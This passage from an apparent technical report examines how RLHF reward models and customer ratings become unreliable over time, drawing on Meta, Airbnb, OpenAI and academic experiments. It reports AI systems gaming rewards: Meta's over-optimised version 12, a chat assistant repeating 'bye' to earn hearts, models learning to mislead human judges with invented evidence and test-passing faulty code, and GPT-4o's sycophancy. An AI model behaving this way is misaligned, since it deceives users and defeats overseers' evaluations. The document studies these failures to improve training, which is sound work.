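*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general argument that when a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, training finds the best approximation for the replies in its data. Once the policy produces different replies, a different approximation would be better. More labels on the old replies, even an unlimited number, do not fix this.

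The policy also affects which mistakes people get a chance to correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats repeated training as a game between the policy and the reward model, because the policy produces the reward model's next training data and the reward model guides the policy's training. If the shop's reward model overrates warmth, retraining will make most drafts warm. Few of the next pairs will then compare a plain draft with a warm one, so support agents can rarely show that they prefer the plain one.

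Other things changed at Meta over the same months. Users brought new topics and characters. The 30 September version relied heavily on pictures that characters sent without being asked, which earlier labels are very unlikely to have covered. Different annotators may have worked on different batches. Nie and colleagues also say that some questions for annotators changed as new features and faults appeared.

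The table does not show how much each of these causes contributed to the drop, because several things changed with each new batch. If a company saw the same drop, it would not be evidence that its support agents had been careless.

### Accuracy on older batches

Later models still predicted the earlier labels. The December model scored 0.742 on September's static batch, slightly better than the September model did. Nie and colleagues credit their annotation guidelines, which they say they changed as little as possible.

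This is evidence against a large reversal in annotators' standards. If annotators had preferred playful replies in September and restrained ones in December, a reward model with no record of the date would have had difficulty fitting both sets of labels. It might still have fit both if the conversations contained clues to their batch, such as pictures or phrases typical of one version. Training a model only on the later batches and testing it on September's would have been a stricter test, but every model in the table was trained on the September labels.

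The guidelines may also have changed more than this explanation implies. Elsewhere in the report, Nie and colleagues say that they adjusted the guidelines after the November release because the characters were overusing emoji. This could have affected the December batch, but if so, it did little harm, because the November model predicted that batch better than either earlier model predicted the batch after its own. Stable guidelines probably help, but Meta did not compare them with unstable ones.

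Nie and colleagues also cite accuracy on all the static labels together, which rose from 0.652 for the September model to 0.746 for the December model. Much of this rise was to be expected, because each later model had trained on one more of the batches it was tested on. The combined score also obscures the problem that matters most for retraining, which is low accuracy on new batches. The September model scored 0.652 overall but only 0.56–0.58 on every new batch. A company would learn more by testing its current reward model on each new batch before adding that batch to the training data.

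In customer service, steady accuracy on old labels can be a bad sign. After the refund rules change, a reward model that still agrees with the old labels will score the wrong replies higher, unless its input includes the rule that applied. Social chat has fewer such changes, so Meta could keep its old labels with less risk.

### Version 12

Before releasing a new version, Meta used reward models to compare the new version's replies with those of the previous one. It calculated the win rate, the share of prompts on which the new reply scored higher, separately for prompts from users and from internal testing. After release, Meta gave randomly chosen users the new version for a week and compared them with users who had the old one. Engagement breadth reflects how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth reflects how much they were used by people who used them at all.

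Version 12, released on 25 November 2024, had the highest user win rate of any version, 70.7%. Its win rate on internal prompts was 43.7%, so the reward model scored the old version higher more often there. In the live test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
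| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues explain the failure as over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had produced with simulated labels. Nobody at Meta could have seen this from the user win rate alone. From version 8 to version 11, every rise in that rate had come with a rise in breadth, so a team relying on it would have expected version 12 to be the best yet.

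A reward model that is right on only 57% of new pairs can still identify the better of two versions if its errors are random, because a win rate averages over many prompts. But if the model scores emoji too highly, for example, it will favor whichever version uses more of them across many prompts, and averaging will not remove that bias. Nie and colleagues partly blame emoji, although according to their appendix only 16.7% of version 12's replies contain them, a smaller share than in most earlier versions.

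Meta afterwards decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%. This limit is based on a single failure, and the record does not support it very well. Versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful despite user win rates above 65%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14's user win rate was 68.1%.

The gap between the two win rates was a clearer warning, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The internal win rate was also informative by itself, since the three versions with the lowest rates (8, 12 and 15, all near or below 50%) were the only ones without a clear gain in breadth. With eight versions to compare, this pattern could be luck. The harm done by version 12 is also uncertain, since the margin of error puts its loss of depth anywhere from 0.2% to 5.6%.

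A support team could copy the method by keeping a set of test cases written by staff and checking whether a new assistant improves as much on them as on recent customer messages. It would need a different final test, and repeat contact within a couple of days, which T-Tech counts, would be a better measure than time spent chatting. People may spend longer with a chat character because they are enjoying themselves, but a customer who spends longer with a support assistant may still not have an answer.

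### Mistakes that are harder to see

Annotators can also find new replies harder to judge. Meta's annotators had more trouble choosing between two good responses as its Llama 2 models improved. Models also make fewer mistakes as they improve, and the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 200 of every 1,000 replies wrong and support agents catch 60% of the errors, so they report 120 and miss 80. After some months of retraining, only 100 replies in 1,000 are wrong, but these errors are subtler and the agents catch 35%, so they report 35 and miss 65. Reported errors have fallen by 71%, but errors that reach customers have fallen by only about 19%. The agents also produce far fewer corrections for the next round of training.

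The best-known experiment on this effect used models that are small by current standards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from a model before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to check a short program, which they could run and test.

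RLHF raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct. Wen and colleagues examined questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With a reward model built for the story task, readers approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after. With a reward model trained on general chat preferences, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

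The later arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less and cited invented evidence more convincingly, and the later faulty programs passed the simple tests that people tend to write. The judges put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. A company that checked only how long its annotators spent on each item would therefore have missed the change in the answers.

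Later work casts doubt on how much of this would occur under ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The policy usually could not check either.

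Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original set-up. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text explains why the policy failed to learn, but the fall in accuracy also depended on something else in the original set-up, perhaps the older model. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study, so nobody has shown whether the corrected model would still mislead people.

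Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies have to shorten their training texts, and that people with little time cannot check a long document either. This defence is weak for a laboratory with good data but stronger for customer service, where the assistant's records may be incomplete, as they were at T-Tech. If the shop's reward model has no access to the courier note or the refund rules, it can only score promises on whether they sound right, much like the reward model in the story task. The experiment is therefore a reasonable warning about training on incomplete records, but weaker evidence that assistants learn to mislead people when the records are complete.

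The test closest to customer service comes from an online marketplace. *RLHS* (2025) compares assistants trained with DPO on immediate feedback with others trained on feedback that took some of the later consequences into account. People were slightly more satisfied at first with the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but their satisfaction dropped sharply once they learned the outcome. The coat's owner would be in the same position with draft B. The assistant trained on the later feedback served people's interests better. Support agents know the rules and are harder to fool, but they also choose between drafts before anyone knows how the case will end.

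## Customer ratings as a training signal: experiments and a failed release

Customers' reactions are free and can be plentiful. An assistant handling 100,000 conversations a week would collect 6,000 ratings in that time if 6% of customers left one. That is comparable to the number of cases Airbnb's support agents labelled in their whole pilot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what everyday users want.

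Customers choose whether to leave a rating, so those who do may differ from those who don't. A rating also records how a reply made the customer feel, usually before they know whether it was right.

### How response rates distort a survey

Suppose 1,000 customers contact the coat shop in January and the assistant satisfies 800 of them. If 5% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones answer the survey, the shop receives 40 answers from each group. The survey shows 50% satisfaction when the true figure is 80%. In general,

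reported odds = true odds × (response rate of satisfied customers / response rate of dissatisfied customers)

Here the true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1, but satisfied customers respond at a quarter of the rate of dissatisfied ones, so the reported odds are 1 to 1. If the ratio of response rates stays the same, the survey still shows the direction of any change in satisfaction. If the assistant improved enough to satisfy 85% of customers instead of 80%, the reported figure would rise from 50% to 59%.

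Suppose that in March the shop moves its survey from email to the chat window, and only 10% of dissatisfied customers answer because many have already closed the window. Reported satisfaction jumps to 67% although the assistant is no better. If true satisfaction had fallen to 70%, reported satisfaction would be 54%, which would look like a small improvement on January. Joe Hopper, who runs a market research firm, warns that satisfaction survey results may shift only because of who was willing to answer.

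Selection can also distort training, even when response rates hold steady. Suppose a reward model scores replies by their log-odds of a positive rating. If the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied customers' response rates is the same for every reply, it adds the same amount to each score and cancels when the model compares two replies. It doesn't cancel if the reply affects who leaves a rating. For example, a plain reply and a warm one might each satisfy 80% of customers, with 20% of dissatisfied customers rating either reply. If 5% of satisfied customers rate the plain reply and 10% rate the warm one, the plain reply gets 50% positive ratings and the warm one 67%, a gap of 0.69 in log-odds. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the warm reply over the plain one by about 1,000, although customers are equally satisfied with both.

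### Evidence from support surveys

The invented survey understates how satisfied customers are, but the real support surveys in two studies seem to overstate it.

Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, analysed 166,843 chats between Samsung's support staff and customers with questions about mobile phones. Only 16.2% of customers answered the survey at the end, and 79.7% of those gave three or more stars out of five. Using a classifier trained on the rated chats, the researchers estimated that 45.5% of the other customers would have given three or more stars.

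The classifier was trained on roughly equal numbers of dissatisfied and other customers, although only about a fifth of raters were dissatisfied. That tends to make a classifier predict dissatisfaction too often, but the effect here is probably small. Its published test results imply it caught 82.5% of dissatisfied raters and wrongly flagged between a fifth and a quarter of the rest. Correcting for both errors would put the share of dissatisfied non-raters at 45–48%. This correction assumes the classifier worked equally well on unrated chats, which is doubtful. When three people judged 100 of those chats, the classifier's kappa with their majority verdict was only 0.30.

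*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to estimate satisfaction in 8,880 support sessions at a consumer-goods company. Customers had rated about 6% of the sessions. On a five-point scale, the model's estimates averaged 3.62 for the rated sessions and 2.91 for the unrated ones. The estimates also suggest that customers who left ratings had needed less effort to get help.

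A low response rate alone does not show that a survey is misleading. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that the bias equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who did not. At the consumer-goods company, that comes to about two-thirds of a point.

Both studies infer the satisfaction of silent customers from text, which is a rough guide because an unhappy customer may write "ok, thanks" and leave. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the estimates. They could check the estimates only against customers who had left ratings, and the correlation was about 0.65. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 support conversations, found that a similar method identified only 31% of the conversations that customers had rated three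 or below.

Hospital surveys, which have a longer history, can make patients seem either more or less satisfied than they are. *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients' experiences* cites research in which patients who answered early reported fewer problems than those who answered late or not at all. In *Construction of a questionnaire measuring outpatients' opinion of quality*, however, less satisfied groups, such as young patients and those on a first visit, were overrepresented. A company therefore can't assume that its ratings are too high or too low, and the error may differ between groups of customers. At Samsung, Park and colleagues found similar satisfaction scores in countries such as India and the United Kingdom, but response rates there were only 1–3%, so an assistant trained on such ratings would learn mostly from Americans.

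### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Training on reactions also changes how an assistant writes, which adds to the problem of selection. Han and colleagues tested this with Meta AI, a general chat assistant. Users can press and hold on a reply to add a heart (a "Love reaction"), and they did so for about one reply in 1,000. The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were most strongly linked to users returning. Users whose share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to add hearts and to return.

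The team took a million replies from real conversations, 10% of which had a heart reaction, and trained a reward model to predict which replies had one. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples, though most users never react even to good replies. The reward model therefore learned what prompts people to react, which is not the same as what makes a reply useful.

Meta then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on this reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' labels, stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

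| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The assistant got more hearts partly by becoming more cheerful, but it also learned to say goodbye. Users often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had sent unclear messages.

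Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The word "bye" appeared in about 2,080 more of those replies. Han and colleagues saw obvious gaming of the reward only in the aggressive version, but the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled in the moderate version. Counting stock phrases may therefore reveal the problem before it is obvious to someone reading the replies.

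The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions that Meta had not trained directly to earn hearts, its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts when users tried that version. But hearts were an incomplete measure of quality. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and they recommend using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

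It is hard to guess from this experiment how large the effect would be in customer support. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which support assistants rarely handle. But support conversations tend to end with thanks and good wishes, so an assistant trained on customers' reactions could learn the same habit.

### Four biases in user reactions

Nie and colleagues, who developed Meta's chat characters, also trained models to predict reactions such as thumbs-ups and hearts. They concluded that four biases made these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. The coat-shop examples below are invented.

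| Bias | Finding in social chat | Invented example in customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer | The assistant should ask when the coat arrived, but it learns to answer without asking because only answers earn thumbs-ups |
| Ending bias | Users tend to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common | "Glad I could help, have a lovely evening!" earns a thumbs-up, so the assistant learns to say it before settling the refund |
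| Uneven ratios | The balance of positive and negative reactions varies with the kind of conversation | Customers like replies that locate a parcel and dislike refused refunds, so the reward model gives even correct refusals a low score |
| Confounding context | The reward model relies too much on the mood of earlier messages | A customer who is furious with the courier gives a thumbs-down to a correct reply |

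Delayed feedback and the ending bias are likely to do the most harm when the reward model compares several replies to the same message, because they favour some replies over others. An angry earlier message is the same for every candidate reply, so its effect largely cancels out. The effect of uneven ratios partly cancels out too, but not when one draft refuses a refund and the other promises it. For the coat's owner, the reward model would give a higher score to draft B, which falsely promises the refund.

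Biases that cancel within one conversation can still skew the training data when engineers select examples from many conversations. If they keep only replies above a certain score, they may get many parcel-tracking chats and very few difficult disputes. The assistant would then get little training on the cases where mistakes are most serious.

Nie and colleagues found that predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation largely agreed with their main reward model. Both scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12, which then did poorly in its live test, so agreement between the two kinds of feedback gave little protection against a bad release. Meta afterwards used both predictions only as extra scores when choosing among several generated replies for the training data. This use is gentler because it can select only from replies that the models already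 write.

A support team would have to be careful about copying Meta's choice of signals. Another message within ten minutes usually suggests that a social chat user is enjoying the conversation, but a support customer may be writing again because the first reply didn't address the problem.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

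OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and made other changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

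An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main reward scores draft A, which correctly offers an exchange, 0.20 points above draft B, which makes a false promise. A new reward based on thumbs ratings raises B's score relative to A's by 0.15 points, and another training change raises it by 0.10. With either change alone, A still scores higher, so engineers who tested each one separately would not see B come out ahead. With both, B leads by 0.05 points. If the starting model writes the two drafts equally often and β is 0.1, the share of replies that match A falls from 88% to 62% with the thumbs reward alone and to 38% with both changes.

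Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The tests did not cover sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and chose to release the update.

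OpenAI's rollout of the GPT‑4o update started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and feedback, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the sycophancy and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

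It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI's account, written within days of the rollback, does not compare the update with a version trained without that reward. Meta's experiment is stronger evidence that training on user reactions can change an assistant's behaviour, because only the weight on hearts differed between versions. The GPT-4o case shows that such a change can pass a large company's normal checks. In its small user trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and how much people use the model. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model can do well on all three.

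OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. A support team could similarly let senior support agents hold back an update because its replies seem wrong, without waiting for ratings to fall. Waiting would be riskier for the shop than it was for OpenAI, because people can notice flattery as soon as they read it, but the coat's owner would learn that draft B was false only after five working days had passed without a refund.

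### Resolution and repeat contact

Customer ratings still have some value, because customers can notice failures that automatic judges miss. Hong and Potteiger read 39 conversations that GPT-4.1 had scored at least two points above the customer's rating. In 23 of them, the assistant had been fluent and polite but had done only part of what the customer asked. One customer wanted to know where to buy a 1.8 kg pack but kept receiving general guidance, and gave a rating of one where the model had predicted a four.

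Engineers can train a reward model on single ratings almost as well as on preference pairs. Han and colleagues tested this by keeping one reply from each pair in an existing dataset and labelling it good or bad. The reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate than one trained on complete pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. However, the labels came from the original pairs, so the test did not account for customers who leave no rating. It shows that single ratings are a workable format, but it does not show that customers' ratings are as informative as annotators' choices.

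Customers may like a conversation that leaves their problem unsolved, and this is the clearest weakness of ratings. Hong and Potteiger also read 44 conversations that customers had rated at least two points above the model's estimate. In 29 of them, the problem was still unresolved when the chat ended. One customer was missing the largest item in an order. The assistant could not fix this and only recorded the details, but the customer rated the chat five out of five.

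Training on whether the chat solved the problem would avoid rewarding politeness alone, but it could penalize the right reply. In another of the 29 conversations, the assistant passed the case on and told the customer to expect an answer within two working days, which may have been the best it could do. If only problems solved within the chat counted as successes, the assistant might learn to keep cases it should hand to a support agent.

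Repeat contact tracks the case for longer, so a pleasant tone is less likely to improve it, but the shop would need to wait long enough to see whether the customer returns. T-Tech's 48-hour window and Alibaba's three-day window would both close before draft B's five working days were up, so both measures would probably record the false promise as a success. Draft A might even score worse than draft B, because a customer who disagrees with a refusal may return the next morning to argue. A two-week window would catch most broken promises, but by then the shop might already have retrained the assistant on labels that marked those replies as good.

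Customers also return for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as a late courier. Han and colleagues warn that signals which are very long-term, or unrelated to particular replies, can be much harder to model. Repeat contact is therefore likely to be noisy, but it need not favour the wrong reply. Suppose 15% of customers return within two weeks of a correct refusal and 40% within two weeks of a false promise, while 60% of ratings for the refusal and 90% for the promise are positive. Many individual labels based on repeat contact would be misleading, but on average they would favour the refusal, whereas the ratings would favour the promise.

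Repeat contact is also a flawed measure, because it falls if customers give up, telephone instead or cannot find the contact page. An assistant could therefore score very well by discouraging people. To prevent this, the shop would need to track customers across all its channels and count unpaid refunds as failures even when nobody complains. Intercom reportedly trains its assistant on resolutions, but no published study appears to compare support assistants trained on ratings with ones trained on repeat contact. The marketplace experiment with delayed feedback suggests that later outcomes can be the better guide, though it did not involve real support cases. Companies can also use outcomes to monitor the assistant without training on them.

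Until someone makes that comparison, the safest way to train on ratings is to limit what they can change. Han and colleagues suggest that future training reward hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two rewards, which lets enough hearts make up for an unhelpful reply. The coat shop could first reject any draft that breaks its refund rules and then use ratings to choose among the rest. Customers' preference for warmth would still affect the assistant's tone, but it could not lead the shop to choose draft B.

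## Training comparisons: filtering, mixing and replacing labels

A company can also remove suspicious labels, give old ones less weight or have an AI model do the labelling. In the published experiments, removing weak labels made less difference than one might expect, and old labels often stayed useful. AI judges save a lot of human effort, but they tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so adding more of them helps less than it seems.

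### Filtering suspicious labels

Airbnb uses a language model to filter its support agents' labels before training. The filter removes examples that depart from the assistant's instructions or conflict with what the agent told the customer. Zhao and colleagues trained models on the same batches of labels with and without the filter. It removed 14.3% of the examples for the models that find and rank documents, and 34.5% for the model that writes replies.

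| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 0.394 | 0.402 |
| Overlap with the documents that people cited | 0.112 | 0.131 |
| Helpfulness | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Correctness | 0.880 | 0.880 |

Only document search and citations clearly improved. Removing a third of the reply-writing model's training examples did not noticeably change its helpfulness. Perhaps the removed examples did little harm, or perhaps having fewer labels offset the benefit of cleaner ones.

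The first three numbers in the unfiltered column match, to the third decimal place, the ones Airbnb reports for models trained on labels from its earlier annotation process. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If someone reused the earlier results, the comparison shows the difference between two sets of labels, not the effect of the filter. Zhao and colleagues also report in an appendix that the search model did best when its training data included labels that reviewers had disputed, which is hard to reconcile with a large gain from filtering.

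An automatic filter may also discard good labels. Airbnb had a language model and human experts check whether the preferences agents gave during conversations were consistent with the agents' replies. The experts judged 72.3% consistent, and the language model 62.6%. The filter would fail to remove labels from agents who send drafts without reading them.

Agents' decisions to use a draft were a more informative filter than their preferences alone. Airbnb first trained its reply model only on pairs in which the agent had marked one draft as "better" or "significantly better". Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only pairs in which the agent had also used the draft, the citation score rose to 0.137, while helpfulness fell to 0.718. An agent may like a draft's wording, but sending it to a customer means vouching for its facts.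 The shop could use the same filter, though it would become less informative if agents began sending drafts out of habit.

### Unanimous labels and single labels

Nie and colleagues at Meta tested whether it is worth paying several people to judge each item. They had three annotators compare each pair of chat replies, then trained reward models on different selections of the labels. They tested each model against one randomly chosen label per pair and, separately, on the pairs where all three annotators agreed.

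| Labels used for training | Accuracy on random single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including contradictory ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on one random label worked as well as training on unanimous ones, which fits the theory that scattered mistakes do limited damage. The choice of test set mattered much more. The models seemed to have learned almost nothing when tested on single labels, but showed a gain of about four points when tested on unanimous ones. A second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, showed a gain of about two points on single labels and five to six on unanimous ones.

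If annotators agree on half of the test pairs and split on the rest because the replies are equally good, a four-point gain on the first half is only a two-point gain overall, which sampling error can easily hide. A company that can afford three annotators for only some of its items should therefore use them on the test set.

However, unanimous pairs also tend to be the easy ones, so a test made up only of these would be a poor measure of how well an assistant handles long disputes. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in training too. When support agents disagree over the two coat drafts, it is better to settle the matter by looking up the refund rule than to drop the pair.

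Engineers can also filter out careless users instead of individual preference pairs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users replies from a stronger and a weaker model and tracking their choices over time. Attentive users should favour the stronger model, while careless ones should pick each about half the time, so the method estimates how attentive each user is and trains only on the attentive users' choices. However, it assumes everyone should prefer the stronger model's replies. A customer who consistently wants one short sentence could look careless if the stronger model writes three paragraphs.

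### Mixing old and new labels

Airbnb got better results from a mixture of old and new labels than from new ones alone. The share of relevant documents among the top eight was 8% higher on older test cases and 4% higher on recent ones, so the old labels still helped with current work. Zhao and colleagues used equal parts old and new data for the reply model and found that one part old to two parts new worked best for the ranking model. These results cover a short period, and a document about broken zips probably stays relevant longer than a preference between two drafts stays correct.

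Meta's experiment on prompt freshness seems to support the opposite conclusion. Nie and colleagues continued reinforcement learning from one version of their chat model twice, once with prompts from conversations with the latest model and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth than the model trained on older ones.

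The two results are compatible because Meta varied the conversations used to train the policy, while Airbnb varied the human labels. A support team could keep last year's labels for its reward model and still train the assistant on last week's messages. The team would need to test for itself whether that makes replies more correct, because Meta measured only how much people used the characters.

An assistant trained on recent conversations can also pick up bad habits from them. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emoji could not earn reward. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If the shop's past chats are full of long apologies, cleaning the labels alone may not stop the assistant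 from writing more of them.

### How far back to keep labels

Keeping more old labels reduces random error but biases the estimate toward what people used to prefer. The best number to keep depends on how many new labels come in and how quickly the right answer changes.

Suppose the shop wants to know how often careful support agents currently prefer the warmer of two correct replies. It receives n independent labels a week. The true share is near 50% and moves steadily in one direction by c a week. The shop averages all labels from the last w weeks and gives each the same weight. Those labels are w/2 weeks old on average, so the estimate lags behind the truth by cw/2. The variance from random error is 0.25/(nw). The expected squared error is therefore

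(cw/2)² + 0.25/(nw)

which is smallest when

w = (0.5 / (n · c²))^(1/3)

With 50 labels a week and a change of one percentage point a week (c = 0.01), w³ is 100 and the best window is about 4.6 weeks. With 500 labels a week, w³ is 10 and the best window is about 2.2 weeks, because the shop no longer needs old labels to keep random error down. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

| Window | Lag behind the current share | Total error, 50 labels a week | Total error, 500 labels a week |
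|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 2.2 weeks | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 4.6 weeks | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 12 weeks | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

With 50 labels a week, the shop can use any window between three and seven weeks and keep the error below 4.5 points. Correlation between annotators matters more than the exact window. If the agents have the same manager and the same difficult week, and their 50 labels carry only as much information as five independent ones, the best window grows to ten weeks.

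The rate of one point a week is invented, and published measurements of ageing are scarce. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports one for a system that predicts which items users will choose. The system's accuracy fell to 97% of its initial level after a week and to 92–94% after a month, depending on the measure. The shop couldn't put these figures straight into the formula, because they measure a loss of predictive accuracy rather than a shift in one preference, but they do show that a few weeks can matter.

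The calculation fails if the change is sudden. After a new refund rule, the shop should discard or correct its old refund labels and keep its labels about zips. The formula also treats the latest judgements as the target, which is wrong if the agents are tired.

### Preference training that discounts old labels

A window gives a label full weight until a cutoff and none after it. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) instead reduces the weight gradually as the label ages. Its method, NS-DPO, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present time step, t is the time step when someone gave the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a label from 14 steps before the newest ones has about half their weight. At γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

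To test the discounted method, Son and colleagues spread 10,000 pairs of chat replies at random over 100 time steps. One public reward model labelled the pairs from before a chosen date, and a different one labelled those from after it. They trained a version of Llama 2 on these labels and checked it against the second reward model's preferences. When nearly all preferences reversed and the change came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and the discounted method was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate. When preferences did not change, the two methods did equally well. In separate tests with gradual change, the discount improved accuracy by around ten points. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped.

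The benefit depended on how many preferences changed. In the first test, the methods performed about equally when 70% or fewer of the pairs reversed. A new refund rule would affect a small share of the shop's pairs, so discounting labels on every subject might do little for the assistant overall while weakening good labels on other subjects. Discounting only the refund labels could help more, because the rule might reverse most of them.

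Son and colleagues also had advantages that a company might lack. In some tests, they set the discount using the known date of the change. The shop knows when it changed its refund period, but would not know when customers began to find long apologies irritating. The researchers' newest labels were also correct by design, unlike those a tired team would produce.

More recent methods try to forget only outdated preferences. *PEARL* (2026) studies cases where only some users change their minds. In one simulation, 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds. Every method performed worse during the shift. Afterwards, PEARL's average reward recovered from 0.589 to 0.641, 3.6 points above that of a method that had kept relying on its old predictions. PEARL is useful when preferences change and then settle, but it offers little protection while they are changing.

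Unlike the tests above, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used people whose judgement had actually shifted, though in simple video games and over minutes instead of months. Fifty people continuously scored a game-playing program as it learned. They often gave very different scores to similar behaviour at different times, perhaps because they expected more as the program improved. Ji and Chen therefore compared only scores that the same person gave within about five seconds, and treated small differences as ties. The program kept learning from these comparisons after the person had stopped scoring.

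With feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, this method beat training on the raw scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than training on the raw scores in one game. Results improved when the reward models fitted to all 50 people voted on each comparison.

Preference pairs already have this protection, so the method would be more useful for single ratings. For example, the shop could compare only ratings the same reviewer gave on the same afternoon.

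### AI judges as annotators

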